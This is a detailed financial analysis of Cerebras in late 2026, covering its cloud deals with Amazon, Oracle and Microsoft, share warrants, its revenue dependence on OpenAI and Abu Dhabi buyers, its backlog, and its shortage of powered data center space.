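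OpenAI already runs Codex-Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras machines, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure. If Azure has only the slower versions, customers who want the fast ones have a reason to buy from OpenAI directly. Microsoft might be able to offer the same speed with its own supply of Cerebras computing.

The agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI reached in October 2025 probably gives Microsoft the rights it would need to offer a faster version of OpenAI's models. According to the summary of *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, the agreement extended both Azure's exclusive rights and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until at least 2030–2032. The companies may have changed these terms since, but Microsoft could offer a faster version without exclusive rights. It needs permission to run the models on hardware of its choice, and it seems to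 have that, because The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that the Maia 200 was running OpenAI's models.

If Microsoft rented machines in Cerebras's own data centers, it would have to put copies of OpenAI's models on another company's premises. OpenAI already accepts this under its own contract with Cerebras, so security probably wouldn't rule this out, but Microsoft would still need the right to do it. Neither company has said whether the agreement allows it.

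Engineers have to adapt a model's software before it can run on Cerebras's wafers. They have already done this for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the engineering should be easier than usual. Microsoft could save months if Cerebras is free to reuse that work, but OpenAI may have reserved it for itself or negotiated limits on what Cerebras can offer to competing services.

Azure could therefore probably offer OpenAI's fast models, but nothing published shows that Microsoft intends to. Microsoft could also use Cerebras's chips without OpenAI's consent, to run its own MAI models or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-OSS-120B, the OpenAI model that Cerebras used to demonstrate the CS-4, is open-weight.

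OpenAI could also be the user of Microsoft's Cerebras capacity, since Microsoft has to supply OpenAI with an enormous amount of computing, but this would make little sense for OpenAI. It can buy from Cerebras directly, and it earns the right to nearly free Cerebras shares when it does. Directions on Microsoft notes that executives gave no figure for how much of Microsoft's capacity goes to big customers such as OpenAI.

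### Is the deal a trial?

Microsoft usually publicizes its important chip deals. It made joint announcements with AMD in July and Intel in November, and executive vice-president Scott Guthrie wrote a blog post about the plans for Maia. On 13 November, the day after Feldman named Microsoft as a customer, a Microsoft engineering blog published a detailed article about new AMD hardware in Azure. The article, *From Silicon to Service* (Bhamare and Daly, 2026), described how Microsoft turns AMD's Helios racks into a cloud service.

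Microsoft's silence would be natural if it were only testing Cerebras's machines. A buyer gains little by advertising equipment it may not keep, and might later have to explain dropping it. Cerebras, by contrast, benefits from announcing any contract with a customer as well known as Microsoft.

Testing is also a normal part of adopting new hardware. Bhamare and Daly describe the testing of Helios racks, from the first time engineers switch one on in a laboratory to "burn-in", when they run many machines hard to expose faults. Cerebras's machines would probably need more preparation than a GPU rack because they require colder water and specially adapted software. Maia systems can run in older data centers that use air cooling. A cautious buyer would start with a few Cerebras machines, or rent some that Cerebras already operates.

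But Microsoft's silence is evidence only that the deal is small by Microsoft's standards. A $500 million contract would equal more than half of Cerebras's expected 2026 revenue but only about 1% of Microsoft's capital spending in one quarter. Microsoft could therefore regard an order that Cerebras's shareholders consider major as an experiment.

A named Azure service with published prices, available in several regions, would be good evidence that Microsoft had moved beyond a trial. So would a fast mode in GitHub's coding assistant that ran on Cerebras chips. Cerebras's filings could also show it, if they disclosed a multiyear minimum purchase or a warrant that Microsoft earned by buying large amounts. The revenue Feldman expects in early 2027 would be much weaker evidence, because Microsoft would presumably pay for a trial too.

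## How do the deals with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft compare?

Cerebras has disclosed more about its agreement with Amazon than about those with Oracle and Microsoft. The Amazon deal is also the oldest, so it gives the best idea of how long a hyperscaler takes to start selling a service after signing with Cerebras. Amazon is currently scheduled to launch its service about ten to twelve months after the announcement.

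### Amazon's agreement

AWS and Cerebras announced their collaboration on 13 March 2026. Amazon (2026) said in the press release that the service would launch "in the next couple of months", but the companies had not yet signed a definitive agreement. Cerebras still described a binding term sheet in its April IPO filing, and MarketBeat (2026), summarizing the earnings call of 23 June, called the definitive agreement newly signed. In August, Cerebras said it expected the launch in the first quarter of 2027. The late contract may explain part of the delay, but even if the two months were counted from June, the service would have launched in August.

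The machines will run in AWS's data centers. Servers with Amazon's Trainium chips will handle prefill, Cerebras CS-3s will handle decode, and Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter network will connect them. Customers will choose a model in Bedrock and send it requests. IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* reports that AWS will also support running both stages on Cerebras machines, and that Cerebras expects most customers to want access to both arrangements.

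Amazon described the combined system as "available exclusively through Amazon Bedrock". That exclusivity seems to cover only the version with Amazon's Trainium chips, because Cerebras has since announced similar systems with AMD and Nvidia. On 1 December, Nvidia said that installation of its joint system with Cerebras had begun in customers' data centers. Oracle and Microsoft both own large numbers of Nvidia GPUs, so they could split the work in the same way without Trainium.

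Neither company has disclosed how many machines AWS will use, what it will pay, or whether it will own them. Cerebras's contracted backlog gives a rough upper limit on the firm part of the deal. The backlog rose from $25.0 billion to $25.4 billion in the second quarter, when the companies signed the definitive contract. Adding the roughly $0.2 billion of revenue Cerebras recorded that quarter, new commitments from all customers came to at most about $0.6 billion, unless other customers canceled orders. Amazon may spend more than that, because Cerebras could have counted part of the commitment in March based on the term sheet, and the backlog excludes payments that depend on use.

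### Amazon's warrant

In June Cerebras gave Amazon a warrant to buy up to 2,696,678 shares at $100 each, as Cerebras (2026) disclosed in its first-quarter filing. A tenth of them, 269,668 shares, vested immediately, so Amazon could buy them at once. The other 2,427,010 vest in stages as Amazon's total payments to Cerebras pass thresholds, which Amazon has five years to reach. The warrant expires on 19 June 2033. Cerebras did not give the thresholds in its description of the warrant, so we can infer little from the number of shares about how much Amazon plans to buy.

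The warrants OpenAI and G42 received let them buy shares for a cent each or less. Amazon's warrant is much less generous, because Amazon profits only when the share price is above $100. The companies probably settled on that figure before the stock market listing. Cerebras had sold shares privately for $89.02 early in the year, but by the time it issued Amazon's warrant they were trading at around $200.

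The table shows what Amazon would have gained by buying the shares and selling them immediately.

| Date (2026) | Share price | Gain on all the shares ($ million) | Gain on the shares vested at issue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June, after first-quarter results | about $202 | about 275 | about 28 |
| 12 November, close | $97.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 November, probable close | $108.72 | 24 | 2 |
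| 27 November, close | $94.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 December, close | about $117 | about 46 | about 5 |

On the day Cerebras announced the Microsoft deal, Amazon had no reason to use its warrant. The warrant still had value because the share price could rise before it expires in 2033. The Black-Scholes formula, a standard method of pricing such rights, values it at about $60 a share at the 12 November price, or $160 million in total. This assumes annual share price volatility of 60%, interest rates of 4%, and that Amazon earns every share. OpenAI's warrant was worth up to $3.3 billion on the same day.

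Cerebras will record a larger cost because it values the warrant as of its issue date. If Amazon earns all the shares, the deductions from GAAP revenue will probably total at least $275 million, even if the share price stays near $100 and Amazon gains almost nothing. The deductions could therefore overstate what Amazon's discount costs shareholders.

### Oracle's agreement

Oracle announced its deal on 27 October 2026 at its annual conference. It plans to offer Cerebras inference to AI labs, businesses and software developers in calendar year 2027, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cerebras to bring fast AI inference to Oracle cloud*. Feldman later narrowed the start to the summer. Mahesh Thiagarajan, the president of Oracle's cloud business, called the service "another ultrafast and deterministic option" for customers. ("Deterministic" here means that response times are predictable.)

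Cerebras was one of several suppliers at the event. *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings* (Nellis, 2026) reported that Oracle would also install Nvidia's newest servers at "multi-gigawatt scale" and offer chips from Google and SambaNova. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are due on Oracle's cloud in 2027. *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute* (Hale, 2026) described this as their first appearance on a rival's cloud. SambaNova competes more directly with Cerebras because it also specializes in inference. SambaNova (2026) said that Oracle planned to deploy its chips for AI labs that need "fast, efficient tokens", which is close to Cerebras's own sales pitch.

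Feldman told Reuters, "We're being deployed in other people's data centers at large scale." Oracle did not say how much Cerebras hardware it would use, according to Dina's *Oracle will offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027* (2026). Its Nvidia order is certainly far larger. Nellis cites Jensen Huang's earlier estimate, made as Nvidia's chief executive, that a gigawatt of the new servers could bring Nvidia up to $40 billion. The $40 billion figure is 14 times the revenue Cerebras expects from all its customers in 2027.

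Even a small share of Oracle's budget would matter to Cerebras. Nellis puts Oracle's planned capital spending at $90–95 billion for the year to May 2027, while Dina gives $70 billion. If Oracle spent 1% of either amount on Cerebras machines, Cerebras would receive $0.7–0.95 billion, a quarter to a third of its forecast 2027 revenue.

Oracle is probably buying the machines, since they will run in its data centers and ServerNews treated the deal as future hardware revenue. Nellis also writes that Oracle did not disclose how it would finance "the chip purchases", although that phrase covers all the suppliers. But Cerebras could still own the machines in Oracle's buildings and take a share of the sales. Or a third party could own them, since Oracle said in September that its customers were increasingly paying for chips themselves.

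Cerebras's shares rose about 9.5% on the day of the Oracle announcement. By 6 November they had fallen to about $90, 19% below their price on 23 October.

### The three deals side by side

| | Amazon | Oracle | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 13 March 2026 | 27 October 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Contract signed | June 2026 | Undisclosed | October 2026 |
| Form | Inference service on Bedrock; purchase or rental undisclosed | Inference service on Oracle's cloud; probably a purchase, but undisclosed | "Cloud deal"; form undisclosed |
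| Owner of the machines | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Where they run | AWS data centers | Oracle data centers | Undisclosed |
| Service opens to customers | First quarter of 2027 (expected) | 2027, probably summer | Undisclosed |
| Cerebras's first revenue | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | First quarter of 2027 (expected) |
| Amount of computing | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
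| Value | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Warrant | Up to 2,696,678 shares at $100 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The dates for Amazon and Oracle are not directly comparable with Microsoft's, because Amazon and Oracle have said when customers should be able to use the service, while Feldman has said when he expects revenue from Microsoft. If Amazon or Oracle is buying machines, Cerebras could record revenue months before the service opens.

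Amazon's experience is also a reason for caution about how soon the Microsoft deal will produce revenue. Feldman expects it within about five months of signing. Amazon will have taken at least six months to get from its definitive contract to the launch, and it had been working with Cerebras since March or earlier. Microsoft could meet Feldman's schedule more easily if it is renting machines that Cerebras already operates.

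### What a hyperscaler adds

A hyperscaler can bring Cerebras business beyond its own orders by selling Cerebras's service to other companies. Cerebras has a small sales operation. It spent $14.7 million on sales and marketing in the first quarter of 2026, about a fifth of what it spent on research. AWS has millions of customers, and its salespeople already deal with many of the large companies that Cerebras would otherwise have to approach one by one.

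Those customers can also start more easily. A bank that wants to use a new supplier usually has to negotiate a contract, review the supplier's security and arrange payment, which can take months. If the bank already uses AWS, it has done most of this work. Its data and software may be there too, in which case it doesn't have to send confidential documents to another company's cloud. Amazon says the Cerebras machines will operate under Nitro, the system AWS uses to keep customers' computing separate, and will have the same security as other AWS services.

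Hyperscalers also have data center space, which Cerebras badly needs. In the first half of 2026, Cerebras signed leases for future data center capacity that commit it to paying about $3.9 billion over their terms. When a hyperscaler puts the machines in its own buildings, Cerebras avoids such a commitment and can save its leased space for OpenAI.

In return, Cerebras gives up part of what the customer pays and much of its contact with the customer. A business using Bedrock chooses a model and a speed, and may not know or care which chip produces the answer. If Amazon later builds a chip that is nearly as fast, it could move those customers to it without their having to change suppliers.

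### Why a listing doesn't guarantee sales

Cerebras has sold through large cloud providers' marketplaces before. Cerebras (2025) announced in July 2025 that customers could buy its inference service through AWS Marketplace, and it later joined Microsoft's marketplace too. These listings seem to have brought in little money. In the first quarter of 2026, two related customers and OpenAI together provided about $160 million of Cerebras's $193.4 million in revenue. All other customers, including businesses that bought directly from Cerebras, provided about $33 million.

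Low marketplace sales may reflect Cerebras's shortage of capacity rather than a lack of interest from customers. A marketplace listing is also a weaker arrangement than the new deals. AWS Marketplace sells other companies' products, and the computing behind Cerebras's listing ran in Cerebras's cloud. Bedrock is Amazon's own service, and Amazon will have equipment there that earns nothing unless customers use it.

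AWS still makes a sale if its salespeople persuade a customer to use a slower model on Trainium or Nvidia chips instead of Cerebras. The combined system helps Cerebras because every request that uses it also uses Amazon's Trainium chips for prefill. Oracle has no such link, and it will offer Cerebras alongside three other makers of AI chips. Microsoft has its own Maia chips to promote.

The choice of models could limit sales further, because customers usually consider the quality of a model's answers before its speed. In March AWS promised to offer open-source models and Amazon's own Nova models on Cerebras hardware. It did not promise Anthropic's Claude models, even though they already run on Trainium, so a programmer who prefers Claude would not benefit from the faster hardware.

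How much Cerebras loses when its machines sit idle depends on the contract. If a hyperscaler buys the machines, the hyperscaler bears the loss, and Cerebras suffers only if the hyperscaler doesn't order more. If the hyperscaler pays by use, Cerebras bears the loss from the start.

### Did anyone expect much revenue before 2027?

Cerebras's published schedules imply that the three deals would bring in little revenue in 2026. In an August filing, Cerebras (2026) scheduled the Bedrock launch for the first quarter of 2027, and the Oracle and Microsoft dates are no earlier. In its first-quarter filing, Cerebras attributed the expected growth of its cloud business to OpenAI. In its June results, it listed dependence on significant customers, including AWS, as a risk, but gave no timing.

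Cerebras expects a jump in hardware sales in the fourth quarter of 2026. If the jump comes from sales to Oracle or Amazon, that company's deal will have produced substantial revenue before its service opened.

The first-quarter filing also gives a rough idea of how much Cerebras needs from the hyperscalers after that. Cerebras expected to record about 16% of its $25.0 billion backlog, or $4 billion, in the two years to March 2028. Its forecasts imply about $3.6 billion of revenue between April 2026 and the end of 2027, and perhaps $1 billion more in the following quarter if growth continues. Contracts it had signed by March 2026 would therefore cover almost nine-tenths of the total, leaving roughly $600 million for newer contracts, further hardware orders and customers who pay by use. This estimate is rough because the backlog includes pass-through costs that the forecasts leave out. If OpenAI's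 capacity arrives late, Cerebras would need considerably more than $600 million from other customers to meet its forecasts.

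## How far does Cerebras depend on a few buyers?

Three customers provided 79% of Cerebras's revenue from July to September 2026, according to its quarterly filing. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, provided 38%, OpenAI 34% and G42 7%. A year earlier, MBZUAI provided 70% and G42 14%, and Cerebras had recorded no revenue from its OpenAI contract. Revenue is less concentrated than it was, but this probably won't last, because OpenAI accounts for most of the business Cerebras has signed but not yet delivered.

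The table converts the shares into approximate dollar amounts of GAAP revenue.

| Customer | Q3 2025 ($ million) | Q3 2026 ($ million) | Change ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI | 95 | 80 | −15 |
| G42 | 19 | 15 | −4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 72 | +72 |
| All others | 22 | 44 | +23 |
| Total | 136 | 211 | +75 |

OpenAI's $72 million nearly equals the whole increase in revenue. Without it, revenue would have grown by less than 3%, because the two Abu Dhabi buyers spent less. The other customers together doubled their spending, which is the most encouraging change, but their $44 million a quarter is still small for a company that expects revenue of $2.85 billion in 2027.

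### The two buyers in Abu Dhabi

Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter describes MBZUAI and G42 as related parties "with respect to each other", meaning they are connected to each other, not to Cerebras. US accounting rules treat two organizations as related if one controls or strongly influences the other, or if the same party controls both. Cerebras doesn't say in the filing which applies. The most likely link is the government of Abu Dhabi, which founded MBZUAI and owns part of G42 through its investment company, Mubadala.

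It makes sense to count G42 and MBZUAI as one buyer, because a single decision in Abu Dhabi or Washington could affect both. Their combined share of Cerebras's revenue fell from 88% in the first quarter of 2025 to 74% in the first quarter of 2026. Looking at G42 alone can make the drop seem much larger, because its share fell from 64% to 11% while MBZUAI's rose from 24% to 63%.

Cerebras first depended on G42. Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42* reports that G42 spent $119.1 million in the first half of 2024, which was 87% of Cerebras's revenue and 97% of its hardware revenue. G42 had also committed to buy $1.43 billion of systems and services. According to the website 7wData, a US government committee that reviews foreign investment examined G42's past ties to the Chinese company Huawei during Cerebras's first attempt to list its shares, and gave its clearance in March 2025.

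G42's share of Cerebras's revenue fell from 85% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, according to PolicyRisk, a site that collects risk disclosures from company filings. MBZUAI became the largest customer, with 62%. Together the two spent about $439 million in 2025, compared with $247 million from G42 alone in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* called the growth "fragile" because it came from a handful of large projects.

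Cerebras needs a US export license, or an exemption, to ship its machines abroad, and nearly all the revenue exposed to that requirement comes from MBZUAI. In the first quarter of 2026, Cerebras recorded $123.2 million of revenue from customers with billing addresses in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. MBZUAI accounted for 63% of Cerebras's total revenue that quarter, or about $122 million. Cerebras seems to bill G42 mainly in the United States.

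### Measuring the concentration

Economists measure concentration by squaring each customer's percentage share of revenue and adding the squares. A company with one customer scores 10,000, and one with ten equal customers scores 1,000. Cerebras scored 45² + 34² = 3,181 in the third quarter of 2026, down from 84² = 7,056 a year earlier, counting the two Abu Dhabi buyers as one. Smaller customers would add at most about 200 points to the latest score if each had less than 10% of revenue.

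Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized customers that would produce it. By that measure, Cerebras went from the equivalent of 1.4 equal-sized customers to 3.1.

| Period | MBZUAI and G42 | OpenAI | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 85% (G42 alone) | none | 7,225 |
| 2025 | 86% | none | 7,396 |
| July–September 2025 | 84% | none | 7,056 |
| January–March 2026 | 74% | 9% | about 5,550 |
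| July–September 2026 | 45% | 34% | 3,181 |

The index fell because OpenAI grew from nothing to nearly the size of the Abu Dhabi buyers. Further growth by OpenAI can't lower it much more. If other customers keep their 21% share, the index is lowest, at 3,120, when OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi buyers have 39.5% each. Once OpenAI's share passes 45%, the index will be higher than it is now. At 70%, OpenAI alone would contribute 4,900 points.

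TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) said in April that customer concentration remained unaddressed. The third-quarter figures are better than those TechInsights had, but mostly because Cerebras has replaced part of one large dependence with another.

### What OpenAI has agreed to buy

OpenAI signed its agreement with Cerebras in December 2025. Claw Times, citing CNBC, reports that Cerebras is to deliver 250 of the 750 megawatts each year from 2026 through 2028. The service lasts three or four years, and OpenAI can extend it to five, so payments could continue into the early 2030s. OpenAI can also order another 1.25 gigawatts for delivery by the end of 2030.

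Cerebras's valuation of more than $20 billion is at least twice the figure Bloomberg reported in January. At $20 billion, OpenAI pays about $27 million per megawatt, or $6.7–8.9 million per megawatt a year, depending on how long the service lasts. The founders write in Cerebras's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) that Cerebras and OpenAI will jointly design future models for future Cerebras hardware, which would make it harder for OpenAI to switch to another supplier.

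The agreement also bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to certain competitors of OpenAI. Cerebras does not name these competitors in its warning to investors, but says the restriction could keep it from working with leading AI companies. Those companies are among the few that could buy on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI can cancel some or all of the contract if Cerebras delivers capacity late or the service fails too often.

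ServerNews reported that OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras expanded in the third quarter, but the expansion was probably small. Even if OpenAI made all of that quarter's estimated $0.7–0.9 billion of new commitments, that money would buy only about 34 megawatts at OpenAI's current price. *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras (NASDAQ* (Prior, 2026) still gave the commitment as 750 megawatts on 5 December, so OpenAI may instead have extended its use of capacity it had already ordered.

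### The loan and the warrant

In January 2026 OpenAI lent Cerebras $1.0 billion at 6% interest to help it build the capacity. Cerebras has to keep the money in a restricted account and can spend it only on approved purposes. It can repay in cash or by providing computing, and OpenAI may waive the interest. The loan matures by the end of 2032.

By the end of June, Cerebras had repaid about $86 million of the loan by deducting OpenAI's bills from it. Cerebras' *Form 8-K* (2026) lists a balance of $918 million. Cerebras records revenue for the services it bills this way but receives no new cash, because OpenAI paid in advance.

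The advance also makes revenue slightly larger than the cash OpenAI pays. Accounting rules treat the advance as financing, so Cerebras records an interest expense and later adds the same amount to revenue. That amount was $39 million in the first half of 2026. Core revenue does not appear to exclude it.

OpenAI earns the 33,445,026 shares covered by its warrant as follows:

- 4,459,337 shares for making the loan, which it earned in January;
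- further shares as Cerebras delivers the 750 megawatts;
- a portion when either Cerebras's market value or OpenAI's payments reach a set level;
- the rest as OpenAI takes the optional 1.25 gigawatts.

At the end of 2025, Cerebras thought OpenAI would probably earn all the warrant shares except those tied to the optional capacity. The warrant expires in December 2035, or within about a week of OpenAI having no commitments or payments left under the agreement. The shares carry no votes, but all of them would make up about 13% of the company, based on shares outstanding in June.

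OpenAI did very well from the loan. In return for it, Cerebras gave OpenAI the right to buy shares for about $45 in total. Cerebras valued those shares at $82.02 each, or $366 million altogether, which is more than a third of the amount it borrowed. At the share price on 4 December, they were worth about $470 million.

### A customer that is also a lender

Deals like OpenAI's can make demand look stronger than it is. OpenAI lends money to a supplier, the supplier uses it to build computing capacity for OpenAI, and OpenAI gets a warrant for the supplier's shares in return for buying that capacity. A large order raises the supplier's share price, which makes the warrant worth more.

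OpenAI seems to want mainly the computing. At Cerebras's valuation of $82.02 a share, the whole warrant is worth $2.7 billion. To earn all of it, OpenAI would have to buy 2 gigawatts, which would cost about $53 billion at the current price per megawatt. The warrant therefore amounts to a discount of about 5%, or about 12% at the $185 listing price. A company that didn't need fast inference would lose a lot of money by buying it just to get the shares.

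The loan is more of a concern because Cerebras may have to repay the balance immediately if the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI. In that case, OpenAI can also take control of the money left in the account. Cerebras could afford to repay from the $8.6 billion it held in June, but it would be losing its largest contract at the same time and would still owe rent on the data centers it had leased.

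The warrant gives OpenAI some reason to stay with Cerebras, since it would lose the unearned shares if it left. The shares it already holds would presumably fall in value too. But the shares are too small a part of OpenAI's finances to keep it in a contract it no longer wanted.

### How much of the backlog is OpenAI's?

Cerebras has not said how much of its backlog comes from OpenAI. A low estimate is about $19.8 billion, or 76% of the $26.1 billion backlog at the end of September. This assumes the contract is worth exactly $20 billion and subtracts the revenue recorded so far, which is less than $0.2 billion.

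OpenAI's true share of the backlog may be higher because the backlog includes the data center costs that Cerebras will bill to OpenAI for the first 250 megawatts, and the $20 billion may not. At the rent Cerebras agreed to pay in Alabama, $2.75 million per megawatt per year, 250 megawatts would cost about $2.75 billion over four years. Adding this would bring OpenAI's share to about $22.6 billion, or 87%.

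On these assumptions, all other customers together account for $3.5–6.3 billion of the backlog. That includes anything MBZUAI and G42 have ordered but not received, and any fixed payments from AWS, which Cerebras says is initially leasing its machines under a multiyear contract. Newer cloud contracts with the AI coding companies Cognition and Lovable probably make up some of the rest.

The Abu Dhabi buyers matter much more to current revenue than to the backlog. They have tended to place large hardware orders that Cerebras fills fairly quickly, so their future spending is harder to predict than OpenAI's.

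### OpenAI's share of revenue in 2027

OpenAI will probably provide about two-thirds of Cerebras's revenue in 2027, if Cerebras meets its forecast of $2.85 billion. For the fourth quarter of 2026, Cerebras expects total core revenue of about $320 million and flat cloud revenue, so OpenAI should again contribute about $72 million. The other $248 million would come from other customers, which is roughly $1 billion a year. If they keep spending at that rate in 2027, OpenAI would account for the remaining $1.86 billion or so, or 65%.

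The estimate depends heavily on the other customers.

| Revenue from all other customers in 2027 | OpenAI revenue needed to meet the forecast | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| $0.56 billion (third-quarter 2026 pace) | $2.29 billion | 80% |
| $0.99 billion (expected fourth-quarter 2026 pace) | $1.86 billion | 65% |
| $1.49 billion (half as much again) | $1.36 billion | 48% |

These figures mix GAAP revenue for the customer shares with a core forecast, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about sales.

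The loan balance is consistent with a steep rise in OpenAI's purchases. At the end of June, Cerebras classed $736 million of the loan as due within a year and expected to keep repaying it through services. If OpenAI's bills were about $72 million in each of the last two quarters of 2026, they would have to average nearly $300 million in the first two quarters of 2027 to cover the $736 million.

### Can OpenAI pay?

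Cerebras's shares fell almost 18% on 4 December, to $105.36, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. Prior reports that Oracle, another big supplier to OpenAI, fell more than 9%. Cerebras's shares lost about $23 each, more than the $17 they had gained the morning after Cerebras announced the Microsoft deal. Other AI shares also fell that day, so OpenAI's results may not explain the whole drop.

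OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's internal target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini also cites reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation.

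OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business". It said annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and advertising was "scaling rapidly". Both claims could be true while total revenue was flat, if consumer sales fell or the growth came before October. Cerebras does not appear to have responded publicly.

OpenAI can almost certainly afford its Cerebras bills in 2027. A person familiar with the company's finances told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If that is mostly cash, it would cover nearly three years of losses at this year's rate. The estimated $1.86 billion for Cerebras is less than 4% of OpenAI's current annual revenue, and OpenAI has already paid part of it through the loan.

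The later years are less certain. With all 750 megawatts running, OpenAI would owe Cerebras $5 billion or more a year. It has also made far larger promises to other suppliers. Its Azure commitment alone is $250 billion, and Prior cites an S&P estimate that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's backlog, which is now $664 billion. With annual revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI can't meet all these commitments for long unless it grows quickly or raises much more money.

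If OpenAI had to cut back, the take-or-pay terms would partly protect Cerebras, because OpenAI owes the money even if it leaves the machines idle. But OpenAI can cancel if Cerebras delivers late, and it would have more reason to do so if it were cutting back. It could also ask for a lower price or a slower schedule, and Cerebras could hardly refuse its largest customer.

### How large would the hyperscaler deals have to be?

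For OpenAI to fall below half of Cerebras's revenue in 2027, other customers would have to provide more than half of the forecast total, or about $1.43 billion. If customers other than OpenAI and the hyperscalers keep spending at the third-quarter pace, they will provide $560 million. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft would then need to provide about $870 million, an average of $290 million each.

The result changes if OpenAI buys more, or if other customers keep up the higher pace that Cerebras expects in the fourth quarter.

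| OpenAI's revenue in 2027 | Customers other than OpenAI and the hyperscalers | Needed from the three hyperscalers | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.43 billion | $0.56 billion | $0.87 billion | $2.85 billion |
| $1.43 billion | $0.99 billion | $0.43 billion | $2.85 billion |
| $1.86 billion | $0.56 billion | $1.30 billion | $3.71 billion |
| $1.86 billion | $0.99 billion | $0.86 billion | $3.71 billion |

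The rows with $0.99 billion apply only if no hyperscaler buys any of the extra hardware sold in the fourth quarter. If Oracle is the buyer, its purchases belong in the third column instead.

The hyperscalers could easily afford $0.87 billion, which is about 2% of what Microsoft alone invested in the third quarter of 2026. But they have little time to spend it, because Amazon and Oracle won't open their services until sometime in 2027. If Cerebras earned rental income from the three companies for half the year on average, the contracts would need to be worth about $1.7 billion a year. Outright purchases could bring in the money sooner, but they wouldn't provide recurring income.

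OpenAI's share of revenue could also fall below half if Cerebras delivered capacity to OpenAI late. Revenue from OpenAI would shrink, and the customer mix would look healthier even though Cerebras had missed its forecast.

The amount hyperscalers would need to spend to keep OpenAI below half of Cerebras's revenue rises sharply after 2027. In its first-quarter filing, Cerebras expected to record 45% of its $25.0 billion backlog as revenue between April 2028 and March 2030, or about $5.6 billion a year. If OpenAI accounts for 76–87% of that, it will provide $4.3–4.9 billion a year. The hyperscalers would then need to spend roughly $3.3–4.3 billion a year, assuming other customers spend $0.56–0.99 billion a year. More orders from OpenAI would raise that figure further.

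Selling to hyperscalers would not fully protect Cerebras from trouble at OpenAI, because OpenAI accounts for a large part of Oracle's and Microsoft's backlogs. If OpenAI cut its spending, both companies could have spare computing capacity to sell and less reason to buy more from Cerebras.

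## Can Cerebras deliver what it has sold?

Cerebras has plenty of orders and can probably make most of the machines it needs to fill them. But it is short of data centers with enough power to run those machines, so it has fallen behind schedule for OpenAI. It may also need to raise more money. A short seller has also questioned how long the wafers last, and no public data can settle that yet.

### Why cloud revenue has stopped growing

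Cerebras expects cloud revenue to stay at about $145 million in the fourth quarter because it has run out of powered space for new machines. ServerNews reports that more space will become available in December at the earliest. Even a site that opened on 1 December could add only one month of revenue to the quarter.

Weak demand doesn't seem to be the cause. According to ServerNews, use of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in its "Ultrafast" mode, which runs on Cerebras machines, exceeded all expectations. Cerebras could also run OpenAI's Astra model this way, but lacks the capacity for a full launch.

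Feldman says a lack of land and power, not chip manufacturing, has also delayed deliveries to OpenAI, Reuters reports. In June he told investors that "buildings are the limiting factor", according to Dina.

The fourth-quarter forecast supports him. Cerebras expects hardware sales to double while cloud revenue stays flat. It could hardly plan for that if it were short of machines, but a shortage of buildings might well lead it to sell machines to customers who have their own buildings.

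The shortage is only a partial excuse for Cerebras. ServerNews also reports that the company took longer than planned to sign data center contracts and bring the space into use. Microsoft, which faces the same shortage of land and power, added a gigawatt in one quarter. Cerebras is a small and fairly new tenant, so developers may prefer larger companies.

### 700 megawatts, mostly abroad

Cerebras has about 700 megawatts of data center capacity under contract, up from just over 600 in August. Most of it should be running by mid-2027, according to ServerNews.

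Contracted capacity is space that a developer has agreed to provide, sometimes in a building that doesn't exist yet. Built capacity has power, cooling and machines, but it earns revenue only once a customer starts paying for it. In August, Cerebras described its 600 megawatts as "live and under contract", which combines these stages, and it doesn't regularly report how much is live.

Cloud revenue gives a rough idea of how much capacity Cerebras is running. At the price OpenAI pays, $6.7–8.9 million per megawatt per year, cloud revenue of $145 million a quarter would come from 65–87 megawatts, about a tenth of the contracted total. The true figure is probably lower, because cloud revenue also includes technical support and other services.

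Cerebras also spends money on equipment before the equipment brings in revenue. At the end of March, it had $292 million of data center and computer equipment in use, before depreciation. It had another $295 million of "construction in progress", meaning assets it had spent money on but not yet put into use.

Cerebras plans to have more than 75% of its capacity outside the United States by 2027. ServerNews writes that politics has made data centers harder to build in the United States. Sites in Canada, France and Norway should open within months. Cerebras is also completing a contract for a site in São Paulo, its first in South America. Earlier ServerNews headlines mention a 165-megawatt data center in Finland and a plan for 200 megawatts in Europe by the end of 2027.

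In March about 90% of Cerebras's property and equipment, by value, was in the United States. The company now has to open several large foreign sites at once, each with its own power supplier and building rules, and it needs US permission to export its machines.

The clear advantage of Norway and Finland is that, for much of the year, the outside air can make water cold enough for Cerebras's machines without chillers. However, a request from the United States to Europe and back takes about a tenth of a second. A person waiting two seconds for an answer would barely notice the delay, but a coding agent that made 50 short requests in a row would lose five seconds.

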